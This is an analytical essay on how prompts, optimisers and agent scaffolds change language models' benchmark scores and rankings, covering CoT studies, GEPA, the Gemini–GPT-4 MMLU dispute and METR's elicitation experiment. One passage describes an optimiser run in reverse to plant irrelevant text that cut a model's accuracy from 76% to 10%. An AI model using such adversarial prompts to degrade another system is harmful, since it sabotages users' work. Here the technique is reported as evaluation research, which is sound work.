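The step-by-step phrase added 14.1 points to Llama's score and 2.3 to each of the others, which cut Qwen's lead over Llama from 21.3 points to 9.5. The lead also shrank in log-odds, from 1.33 to 0.83, so the narrowing isn't an artifact of measuring in points.

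The models' replies to the bare question help to explain the difference. On a problem about mixing two fruit drinks, Mathstral worked through the quantities and got the correct answer, 15 litres. Llama opened with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through, then ended by repeating 16. Pushkin and colleagues put the phrase at the start of the model's reply, which discourages it from opening with a guess. Mathstral usually reasons first anyway, so the phrase is rarely necessary.

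Llama trailed Mathstral by 16.5 points on the bare question but led it by 5 with solved examples from the dataset (third row), because Llama gained 12 points and Mathstral lost nearly 10. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a trained model by making it copy an unfamiliar style and format. The last row supports this, since Mathstral did almost as well with examples of its own as with the step-by-step phrase and no examples. Testing new models with only the GSM8K examples is still standard, and an evaluator who did so here would have concluded that Llama was better at school arithmetic.

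### The narrowing in points

Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, studied instructions that a language model writes for a whole category of problems. The method needs no answer key:

1. The model reads three sample questions and writes a strategy for solving each one.
2. It combines the three strategies into a single instruction for the task.
3. The model under test receives that instruction with every new question.

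In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote the instructions and three sizes of Llama 3.1 used them on 23 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. The baseline was a short task description with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Baseline | With GPT-4o's instructions | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
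| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 7.9 | 21% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.3 | 30% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 89.0% | 4.0 | 26% | 0.35 |

The smallest model gained twice as many points from the instructions as the largest. Chen, Huang and Chen take this to mean that smaller models rely more on explicit guidance. But the small model had 38 points of errors to correct and the large one only 15, and the instructions removed a smaller share of the small model's errors. In log-odds, both gained the same amount. The gap narrowed from 23 points to 19, but that isn't good evidence that the small model was better able to use the instructions.

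Chen, Huang and Chen also used a small sample, with 25 questions per task, or roughly 575 in all. If an instruction changed whether a model was right on 15% of them, the standard error would be about 1.6 points for each gain and about 2.3 points for the 3.9-point difference between the largest and smallest gains. Chance could plausibly have produced that difference.

*Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) tested 16 models on 350 quantum programming exercises, using seven prompts. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as much weaker open models. The table shows the spread of their scores under five of the prompts, with the standard deviation in percentage points.

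| Prompt | Lowest score | Highest score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, default | 24.9% | 83.1% | 18 |
| Zero-shot, minimal | 26.6% | 78.6% | 16 |
| Zero-shot, detailed | 17.7% | 80.3% | 20 |
| Five solved examples | 32.3% | 82.6% | 16 |
| CoT | 31.4% | 79.7% | 17 |

Five solved examples brought the models' scores slightly closer together than the default prompt did, mostly by raising the scores of the weakest models. The minimal prompt, which was little more than a request for Python code, reduced the spread just as much, but mainly by lowering the scores of the strongest models. A smaller spread therefore doesn't show that a prompt helped weaker models. The detailed prompt, which specified imports and a software version, lowered the average score by 4.6 points and widened the spread.

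The errors suggest that the examples helped the weaker models by showing them how to lay out a function in Qiskit, the programming toolkit. All the examples came from introductory exercises, so they could teach little about advanced algorithms. Several of the weak open models often used outdated imports or undefined names, while the leading models mostly wrote code that ran but gave the wrong quantum state. A few examples of good form help more with the first kind of error, so the narrowing they produce has little to do with reasoning.

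### Ceilings and regression to the mean

A model that already answers 97% of the questions correctly can't gain more than 3 points from any prompt. This ceiling effect also limits gains at scores well below 100%. If a prompt removed a fifth of each model's errors, a model at 50% would gain 10 points and a model at 90% would gain 2. The gap would narrow from 40 points to 32, even though the prompt removed the same share of errors from both models.

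Several of these experiments show this ceiling effect. Chen, Huang and Chen found little improvement on easy tasks such as evaluating logical expressions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama were already almost perfect. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that CoT gave large models tiny or negative gains on problems that needed only one step. A harder benchmark is a fairer test because it gives the stronger models more room to improve. Where using one isn't possible, log-odds or the share of errors removed can show how much of the narrowing depends on the scale. In the Stanford study by Aali and colleagues, the gap between o3 Mini and Qwen3 4B halved, and it still narrows when measured this way.

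Dividing each gain by the starting score makes the problem worse. *PRIME* (2026) measures sensitivity to prompts this way and reports that it falls as models get larger. On this measure, a rise from 20% to 30% is four times as large as a rise from 80% to 90%, even though both are 10 points and the second removes half of the remaining errors.

Regression to the mean can make a gap appear to narrow even when the prompt has no effect. Suppose two models each have an expected score of 60% under both an old prompt and a new one. In a single run with the old prompt, one model scores 62% by chance and the other 58%. Both score 60% on average with the new prompt, so the model that scored 58% appears to gain 2 points, the other appears to lose 2, and the 4-point gap appears to close.

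The error arises because the evaluator uses the same lucky or unlucky score twice, once to decide which model is weaker and once to calculate its gain. On average, the share of the apparent difference between models that disappears is

variance due to luck / (variance in true scores + variance due to luck)

If the standard deviation is 18 points for the models' true scores and 2 points for luck, this share is 4/328, or about 1%. If both standard deviations are 2 points, half of the apparent difference disappears. The problem is therefore serious mainly for models that were close to begin with. Only luck that changes between the two prompts counts, and a sample of questions that happens to suit one model will usually still suit it when the prompt changes.

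A baseline prompt that suits a model badly has much the same effect, because almost any other prompt will then seem to help that model. An evaluator can guard against both errors by ranking the models on another benchmark before calculating their gains, or by comparing the spread of all the scores before and after the prompt changes. Luck alone doesn't shrink the spread, because some models drift away from the middle while others fall back towards it. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain the smaller spread in the quantum programming results.

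### Why gains might peak in the middle

Any change in accuracy has two parts, the wrong answers that the new prompt corrects and the right answers that it spoils:

gain = (share wrong before × share of those corrected) − (share right before × share of those spoiled)

A prompt's gains on some questions can cancel its losses on others. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt. Switching from "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" raised GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, by up to 60 points, but made almost no difference over the whole benchmark. A change like that gives neither stronger nor weaker models a general advantage.

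For prompts that help, the formula may reconcile the 2022 results with the later ones. Weak models make many errors that a prompt could correct, but they may lack the skill to follow it. Strong models have that skill but make few errors, perhaps because training has already taught them to do what the prompt asks. Models in between would then gain the most.

Suppose that a prompt never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and that the share of its errors a model can correct with the prompt equals its starting accuracy. A model at 10% then gains 9 percentage points, a model at 50% gains 25, and a model at 90% gains 9. The gap between the first two widens from 40 points to 56, while the gap between the last two narrows from 40 to 24. Whether prompting widens or narrows the gaps would therefore depend on the starting accuracy of the models tested. In 2022 nearly all models scored at the low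 end of GSM8K, and today most score at the high end.

Some of the evidence fits quite well. When each Llama model wrote its own instructions instead of using GPT-4o's, the middle size gained most on two of the three benchmarks that Chen, Huang and Chen used:

| Gain in points | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench Hard tasks | 3.3 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Shift cipher (decoding words) | 1.8 | 19.8 | 17.3 |
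| OpenAI Evals tasks | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The 8B model solved under 1% of the ciphers to begin with and under 3% afterwards, so the gap between it and the 405B model widened from 43 points to 59. On the BIG-bench Hard tasks, the 8B model gained 7.9 points with GPT-4o's instructions but only 3.3 with its own. A small model may be able to follow a good instruction that it couldn't have written, so who writes the prompt can determine which model gains more.

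Creative writing seems to show a similar pattern. *Beyond Poetry* (2026) tested models on classical Arabic prose. Including examples in the prompt helped GPT-4o most, made little difference to the stronger GPT-5.4 mini, and made weaker open models less stable.

### A prompt that helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) also gives the mid-range explanation and proposes a "prompting inversion". Khan gave three OpenAI models GSM8K problems with the bare question, a simple CoT prompt, and a constraining prompt that told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid common sense.

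| Model and sample | Question only | CoT | Constraining prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 problems | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 problems | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 problems | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Compared with the bare question, the constraining prompt added 7 points for GPT-4o mini, 9 for GPT-4o and nothing for GPT-5. On the 100 shared problems, it eliminated the 9-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

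Khan explains this with examples. One problem says that Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. With the CoT prompt, GPT-5 read this as "twice as old" and answered that Ben's phone was two years old. With the constraining prompt, it added two years to the age of Suzy's phone and got three. The rule against common sense had kept it from reading the phrase in the ordinary way. The same rule helped GPT-4o by preventing it from adding assumptions that the problem didn't contain.

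The evidence for the inversion is fairly clear on GPT-5, where the constraining prompt did worse than CoT, but not on GPT-4o, where it did better. On GPT-4o, it beat CoT by four problems out of 100. If the two prompts were equally good, four differences would all favor the same prompt one time in eight. On GPT-5, CoT made 48 errors and the constraining prompt made 79, a difference of at least 2.7 standard errors however many problems both prompts got wrong. The constraining prompt didn't do worse than the bare question, though, so "harmful" is too strong unless the alternative is CoT.

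There are other reasons for caution. Khan ran each prompt only once, and in one of the GPT-4o errors that the constraints supposedly prevented, the model had reached the right answer. The paper also describes its GPT-5 as an October 2024 preview, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it's unclear which model produced these scores. However, *Geist in the Machine* (2026) reports a similar result in AI teaching dialogues, where rules written for a weak model's failings made strong models worse.

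Khan's results also count against the idea that training makes prompts redundant. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, yet the simple CoT prompt removed 39% of its errors. Part of this gain may be due to scoring. The CoT prompt asked for a clearly stated final answer, while the bare question didn't, and the scoring program used the last number in a reply when it found no final-answer marker. But the constraining prompt required an explicit "Final Answer:" and still scored no higher than the bare question, so scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

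### Equal scores, unequal gains

Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, found that models with the same starting score gained different amounts from prompting, so a model's strength did not alone determine its gain. Six models labelled what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for an explanation. The task tests classification more than reasoning. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human experts beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement.

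| Model | No examples | All examples from the manual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.54 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| o3 | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.57 | +0.19 |

The first four models started within 0.02 of one another, but their gains ranged from −0.01 to +0.10. The two weakest models gained the most, yet the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 0.10 to 0.13 because Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from last place to second while o3 stayed where it was. With over 10,000 labelled utterances, sampling error can't explain differences this large.

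Redundancy isn't a convincing explanation either, because the examples came from the human annotators' manual and showed where those annotators drew the line between similar moves. A model shouldn't already know that from general training, and neither GPT-5 nor o3 was near a ceiling. GPT-5 did benefit from the examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real moves a model finds with the share of its labels that are right, rose from 0.53 to 0.59. Only o3's F1 score barely changed.

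The family a model belongs to may matter as much as its strength. Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphInstruct*, asked models to write out graphs, or networks of points and links, that satisfied stated conditions, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Compared with a zero-shot prompt, few-shot CoT had these effects:

| Model | Change in score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.042 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.038 |
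| GPT-4o | −0.005 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +0.052 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | +0.040 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +0.050 |

Within the GPT family, CoT widened the gap between weaker and stronger models, much as it had in 2022, but this time the weaker models got worse and the stronger ones only avoided a loss. All three Qwen models gained about the same amount, although the two largest were among the three strongest models in the study. The paper hypothesizes that Qwen's training data contained more code and written reasoning. If this is right, training on reasoning made these models better at using CoT, contrary to the redundancy argument, under which such training should have made CoT unnecessary.

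*GraphInstruct* also reports that mid-range models were the least sensitive to prompts, the opposite of what the mid-range explanation predicts. But this finding rests on only two of the five models in the middle group, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which the paper singles out as stable. The score of another model in that group, Qwen3.5 35B, changed by at least 0.052 between prompts, more than the score of any of the three strongest models.

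The quantum programming results are weak evidence against redundancy. CoT was the best of the seven prompts for only three models, two of which, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had training in reasoning. But if all seven prompts were equally good, CoT would come first for two or three of the 16 models by chance, and it won by only 3 to 4 points in single runs on 350 exercises. Cruz-Benito and Faro also claim that CoT "degrades performance" for the other 13 models, but this claim has a similar weakness because they compare CoT with whichever prompt happened to suit each model best. Averaged over all the models, CoT scored 0.9 points higher than the default zero-shot prompt.

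### Which models count as the middle

In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, Chen, Huang and Sun (2026) also propose that prompts matter most in a "middle capability band". They asked three models to calculate the power flowing through a small electrical network, which takes several rounds of arithmetic with complex numbers. The table shows how often each model came within 5% of the right answer on 50 cases.

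| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 54% | 38% | 2% |
| Description with a solved example | 40% | 38% | 0% |
| Numbered procedure | 16% | 38% | 0% |
| Structured data with a procedure | 22% | 38% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 fits the explanation, since it failed with every prompt. But the strongest model, Gemini, was by far the most sensitive, and the middle model scored 38% every time. The explanation holds only if Gemini counts as a middle model on this task because it can do the calculation but not reliably. That may be true. But if the middle is defined as wherever the prompt matters, no result could count against the explanation. A better test would set the middle range of starting scores in advance, then check whether new models in that range gain more than models above and below it.

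The direction of Gemini's sensitivity to prompts even changed between experiments. In the first experiment, Gemini did worst with the two prompts that made it write out every round of the calculation. When Chen, Huang and Sun repeated the experiment with 100 new cases and closely related prompts, it did best with a prompt that required this.

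## Can a better prompt lift a weaker model above a stronger one?

Suppose model A scores higher than model B. If an evaluator improves the prompts of both models, B overtakes A only if B's gain exceeds A's gain by more than A's original lead. This is hard, because a good prompting method usually helps both models. If the evaluator improves only B's prompt, B just has to gain more than the original lead. Most reports of a small model beating a large one use this easier, one-sided test.

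### What a prompt is worth in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses improvements like these as equivalent increases in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. If a model scores 60% with a new prompt, and would have needed five times as much training compute to reach 60% with the old one, the new prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

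Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. For most estimates, they searched published results for a smaller model that, with some improvement, outscored a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the improvement's compute-equivalent gain. These tests are one-sided because only the smaller model gets the improvement.

Their estimate for CoT uses the PaLM results of Wei and colleagues. Google trained every PaLM model on the same amount of text, so the 540B model took about nine times as much compute as the 62B model. The table shows percentage accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

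| Benchmark | 62B, few-shot | 62B, CoT | 540B, few-shot | 540B, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| MAWPS | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| ASDiv | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| SVAMP | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | 79.0 |
| AQuA | 25.6 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 35.8 |

On GSM8K, CoT added 20.3 points to the 62B model's score. This lifted it above the 540B model without CoT, which used nine times the compute and had led by only 8.3 points. The compute-equivalent gain from CoT is therefore at least 9. But CoT added 39.0 points to the 540B model's score, so when both models used it, the larger model's lead grew from 8.3 points to 27.0 (from 0.72 to 1.13 in log-odds).

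GSM8K was the most favourable of the five benchmarks for the smaller model. On ASDiv, SVAMP and AQuA, the 62B model with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting scored lower than the 540B model without it. When both used CoT, the larger model scored higher on all five benchmarks.

A high compute-equivalent gain can't reverse a ranking by itself. If a prompt makes every model in a family perform as if it had nine times its training compute, a small model with the prompt can beat a model without it that was trained with eight times as much compute. But when both have the prompt, the larger model keeps its eightfold advantage and still ranks higher. The smaller model overtakes it only if the ratio of the smaller model's gain to the larger model's gain is greater than the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's. For the two PaLM models, the gain from CoT would have to be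 about nine times as large for the smaller one.

The estimate of 9 is probably also too high for CoT in general. Google trained PaLM 540B on too little text for its size, so scaling up helped less than it could have. Davidson and colleagues also usually kept the highest estimate they found on each benchmark. When they repeated the calculation with newer models from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, CoT was worth only 1.2 to 2 times the compute on seven of eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On the eighth, AQuA, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one when neither used CoT, so the estimate was meaningless. Most of these benchmarks are less mathematical than GSM8K, which may explain part of the difference.

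A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training barely helps. When Wei and colleagues had models join the last letters of two words, PaLM 8B scored more than 18% with CoT, while PaLM 540B scored 7.6% without it, so the compute-equivalent gain was over 67. But without CoT, 67 times the compute had only raised the score from 2.6% to 7.6%. With CoT, PaLM 540B scored 99%.

The smaller model may also have only a slight cost advantage. Davidson and colleagues estimate that CoT makes each answer up to ten times as expensive, because the model writes more. Cost per token is roughly proportional to model size, so PaLM 62B with CoT could cost about as much to run as PaLM 540B without it.

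### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, Google reported that its new model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. In Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), GPT-4 scored 87.29% with the same prompting method, but it scored higher than Gemini Ultra with each of the three other methods reported.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
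|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Single likeliest answer, no CoT | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| CoT, 32 attempts | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| Uncertainty-routed CoT, 32 attempts | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini by 2.7 |

In the third method, the model answers each question 32 times with CoT, and the most common answer counts. Uncertainty routing, which Google introduced in the report, uses that answer only if enough of the 32 attempts agree. Otherwise, it uses the model's most likely answer without CoT. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using validation questions.

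This reversal meets the full condition. From the second method to the fourth, Gemini gained 6.0 points and GPT-4 gained 3.1. The difference of 2.9 is far more than GPT-4's original lead of 0.2. Google also treated the two models equally, and its main table includes the five-shot scores, where GPT-4 was ahead. But Google based its headline claim on the only one of the four methods that put Gemini first.

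The scores also indicate why routing helped Gemini. Routing changes the result only on questions where the 32 attempts disagree. It raised Gemini's score by 5 points, so Gemini's direct answers to those questions must have been right considerably more often than its most common CoT answers. On the questions where the attempts agreed, CoT did better than answering directly, by 6% of the whole benchmark. CoT therefore tended to help Gemini when the attempts agreed and hurt it when they disagreed. For GPT-4, routing did not improve on the score from taking the most common answer of the 32 attempts.

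Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, replied on 12 December with *Steering at the Frontier*, which applied a method called Medprompt to GPT-4. Microsoft researchers had introduced Medprompt in November for medical exam questions, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). Medprompt combines several prompting strategies and pools the answers from repeated calls to the model. For MMLU, Microsoft extended it to Medprompt+, which adds simpler prompts and uses GPT-4's confidence in each answer to help choose between the results.

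| GPT-4's prompting method | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 86.4% |
| Medprompt, 5 calls | 89.1% |
| Medprompt, 20 calls | 89.56% |
| Medprompt+ | 90.10% |

Microsoft compared the last score with Gemini's 90.04% under uncertainty-routed CoT. GPT-4's lead of 0.06 points is about 8 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 0.25 points. Microsoft reported no result for Gemini Ultra with Medprompt+, so its effect on Gemini is unknown. The result shows that GPT-4 could also reach 90%, but not that it was the better model. Most users couldn't have reproduced the result at the time, because Medprompt+ needed confidence scores that OpenAI's public service didn't yet provide.

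Microsoft also published higher GPT-4 scores on other benchmarks from Google's table.

| Benchmark | Gemini Ultra (Google) | GPT-4 (Google) | GPT-4 (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 53.2%, 4-shot | 52.9%, 4-shot | 68.4%, zero-shot |
| BIG-bench Hard | 83.6%, 3-shot | 83.1%, 3-shot | 89.0%, few-shot CoT |
| HumanEval (coding) | 74.4%, zero-shot | 67.0%, zero-shot | 87.8%, zero-shot |

On HumanEval, the two GPT-4 scores differ by almost 21 points even though both are zero-shot. Google used a previously published figure, while Microsoft's MMLU chart is labeled with a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a newer model rather than a better prompt.

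Medprompt's advantage didn't last long against newer models. *From Medprompt to o1* reports that o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, largely outperformed GPT-4 models with Medprompt, even without special prompting. Adding solved examples to the prompt, a standard way to help earlier models, made o1-preview perform worse. Giving both models the prompt that suits the weaker one can therefore understate the stronger one's lead.

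### METR's experiment with agents

When the concern is safety, a gain from better prompting of one model matters regardless of how that model ranks against others. A developer may release a model after finding that it falls short of some dangerous ability, but the model might reach that ability if someone later finds a better prompt. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators use the best available enhancements and leave a margin for future ones.

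In 2024, METR, an AI evaluation organisation, tried to measure how large that margin should be. It tested GPT-4 as an agent, meaning that a program let the model take actions such as running commands on a computer. The 195 tasks included repairing servers, building simple web services and answering hard science questions. The margins in the table are 95% intervals.

| Version of GPT-4 | Agent program | Success rate |
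|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | Basic, with a worked example | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | METR's most advanced | 38% ± 6 |

Post-training is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions rather than just continue text. OpenAI's post-training added about 26 points. METR found a similar difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's most advanced program.

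METR's own work added 8 points to the agent's success rate, which was not statistically significant. METR adjusted the prompts and gave the agent better tools for browsing, editing files and organising its reasoning. It also used more computation at each step by having the model propose eight possible actions and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, pick one. If the errors in the two success rates are independent, the gain is 8 ± 8.5 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as 16.

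These figures suggest that even with the most advanced program, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than GPT-4 with the basic one. If it trailed GPT-4 by about 26 points when both used the most advanced program, its success rate was around 12%, far below GPT-4's 30% with the basic one.

METR says its estimates could be too high or too low. They could be too high because it chose tasks it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for its agents, which may exaggerate the differences between them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training, so a better prompt might have reduced the 26-point gain.

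On the other hand, the tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. METR left several obvious techniques untried and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service. It also developed most of its improvements on GPT-4 and then reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If METR had put equal effort into GPT-3.5 Turbo, that model might have done better, which would have narrowed the gap between the two.

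METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. Making one less capable seems easier, since two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic program with the same model.

### Optimised cheap models against frontier models

More recent claims of small models beating large ones involve prompt optimisers. In September 2025, Databricks, a data and AI company, reported that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 by about 3% on business tasks after its prompts were optimised with GEPA. The OpenAI model was also roughly 20 times cheaper to serve than Sonnet and 90 times cheaper than Opus. Databricks helped to develop GEPA, so it has an interest in the result.

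The 3% lead appears to be over the Claude models with their original prompts. According to a summary at joshuaberkowitz.us, GEPA also raised Claude Opus 4.1 to its best score yet. If Opus gained more than about 3% from its own optimised prompt, the lead disappears.

The research paper on GEPA is more informative because it reports results for two models before and after optimisation. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, tested Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, neither of them a frontier model. The optimiser works as follows:

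1. It runs the model on a few practice questions and records the model's reasoning, its score and any feedback, such as an error message.
2. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites an instruction.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same questions, the optimiser scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.
4. It chooses the next prompt to rewrite from those that have the best score on at least one validation question. A prompt that solves an unusual question can therefore survive even if its average is low.
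5. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

The table gives scores on separate test questions.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after | GPT-4.1 mini, before | GPT-4.1 mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining documents) | 42.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
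| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

Qwen with optimised prompts beats GPT-4.1 mini without them by an average of 1.8 points. But optimising the prompts for both models widens GPT-4.1 mini's lead from 7.8 points to 10.4.

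The ranking reversed on three of the six tasks. On HotpotQA and PUPA, Qwen led at first and GPT-4.1 mini overtook it. Qwen came from behind only on HoVer, where it gained 17.0 points to GPT-4.1 mini's 5.3. That difference of 11.7 points was just enough to overcome GPT-4.1 mini's lead of 11.0.

Even that reversal depended on a poor search for prompts for GPT-4.1 mini. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen, it scored 54.7% on HoVer, which beat both its score with its own optimised prompts and Qwen's 52.3%. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of successful candidates raised GPT-4.1 mini's score to 56.7%.

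Qwen's prompts also helped GPT-4.1 mini on the other tasks and raised its average by 9.0 points to 62.0. With identical prompts, it led Qwen by 7.2 points, close to its original lead of 7.8. A cheap model's advantage from prompt optimisation may therefore be temporary, since the owner of a stronger model can often copy the prompt.

In other studies that optimised every model's prompts, the weaker model won narrowly at best. On three of the benchmarks in the Stanford study, Qwen3 4B matched Llama 3.3 70B but did not beat it. In the October 2026 chess study by Lesort and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two other models by about 1 and 2 points, but all the models were fairly cheap. These results don't show whether a cheap model can match a frontier model from late 2026 when both have optimised prompts.

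When a weaker model catches up, the reason may be the form of its answers. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (October 2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. A prompt improved by hand added 2.0 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

GEPA's prompt required the model to write only the final answer after its reasoning, and to give exact values instead of decimals. These rules turned answers that nearly matched the answer key into exact matches. A stronger model that already followed them would have gained little, so a 5.6-point improvement could easily put a weaker model ahead. A more flexible marking program might have given the weaker model many of those points without a new prompt.

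A weaker model can also outscore a stronger one because the stronger one has a bad prompt. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for lowering GPT-5 mini's score on AIME 2025 while keeping the task and the required answer format in the prompt. The resulting prompt included irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, below the 27.3% that Qwen3 8B scored before optimisation. Most of GPT-5 mini's replies ended with the placeholder copied from the format instruction instead of an answer.

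## Do tools and agent programs reorder models more than prompts do?

A scaffold includes a prompt, but it also controls what happens after the model replies. A scaffold for repairing software typically runs a loop:

1. It gives the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of the work so far.
2. The model writes a reply that names an action, such as opening a file or running a test.
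3. The scaffold finds the action in the reply, carries it out and adds the result or error message to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

Tools let a model do things it can't do by writing text alone, and error messages let it try to correct itself. Scaffolds also differ in how they shorten a long record and whether they retry a failed action. These additions can raise a score far more than rewording the prompt. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, removing access to tools lowered o4-mini's score on MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark, from 74% to 38%. This 36-point drop is at least four times the effect of prompt design in the same paper. The paper gives no such figure for a second model, so we don't know whether removing tools would change the order of models.

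A model may do better in a scaffold like the one its developer trained it with, because it has learned that scaffold's tool names and formats. Wang and colleagues observed a mismatch when they hid the tools behind a search function. The models had to find a tool and then run it through a general command, but they often called it directly by name, and the scaffold rejected the call. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did this in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations. It scored the same as it had before the tools were hidden, but used three times as many tokens.

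Developers' own scaffolds seem to help their models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, an academic scaffold, and 72–75% with xAI's own. But xAI's scaffold might be better for every model, and only testing other models in it could rule that out. Models also don't always do best with their own developer's scaffold. In the medical tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with OpenAI's Codex in all four areas. On browser tasks, it scored 26% with Claude Code and zero with Codex.

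### How far scaffolds move scores on SWE-bench

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed public submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. Fewer than half of the 134 submissions clearly named a single model. From those, the researchers identified 55 combinations of 34 scaffolds and 30 models.

The best and worst scores differed by a median of 15.6 points when the same model was run with different scaffolds, and 12.0 points when the same scaffold was run with different models. Resubmitting the same scaffold and model later changed the score by a median of 5.4 points. For comparison, METR's most advanced agent program added 8 points to GPT-4's success rate in 2024.

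The two medians don't show that scaffolds matter more than models. A range tends to grow with the number of scores in it. If scores follow a bell curve, two of them differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of nine differ by 3.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest range, 29.8 points, and appeared with nine scaffolds. The teams also chose which combinations to submit, and some put in more work than others. And a scaffold that added 15.6 points to every model wouldn't change their order.

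Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula with no interaction, in which each score is the sum of an overall level, a scaffold effect and a model effect. It explained 98.9% of the variance in 20 scores from 10 scaffolds and 7 models. This is weak evidence that interactions are small, because the formula has 16 free parameters (one overall level, nine scaffold effects and six model effects) and would explain 79% of the variance in 20 random numbers, on average.

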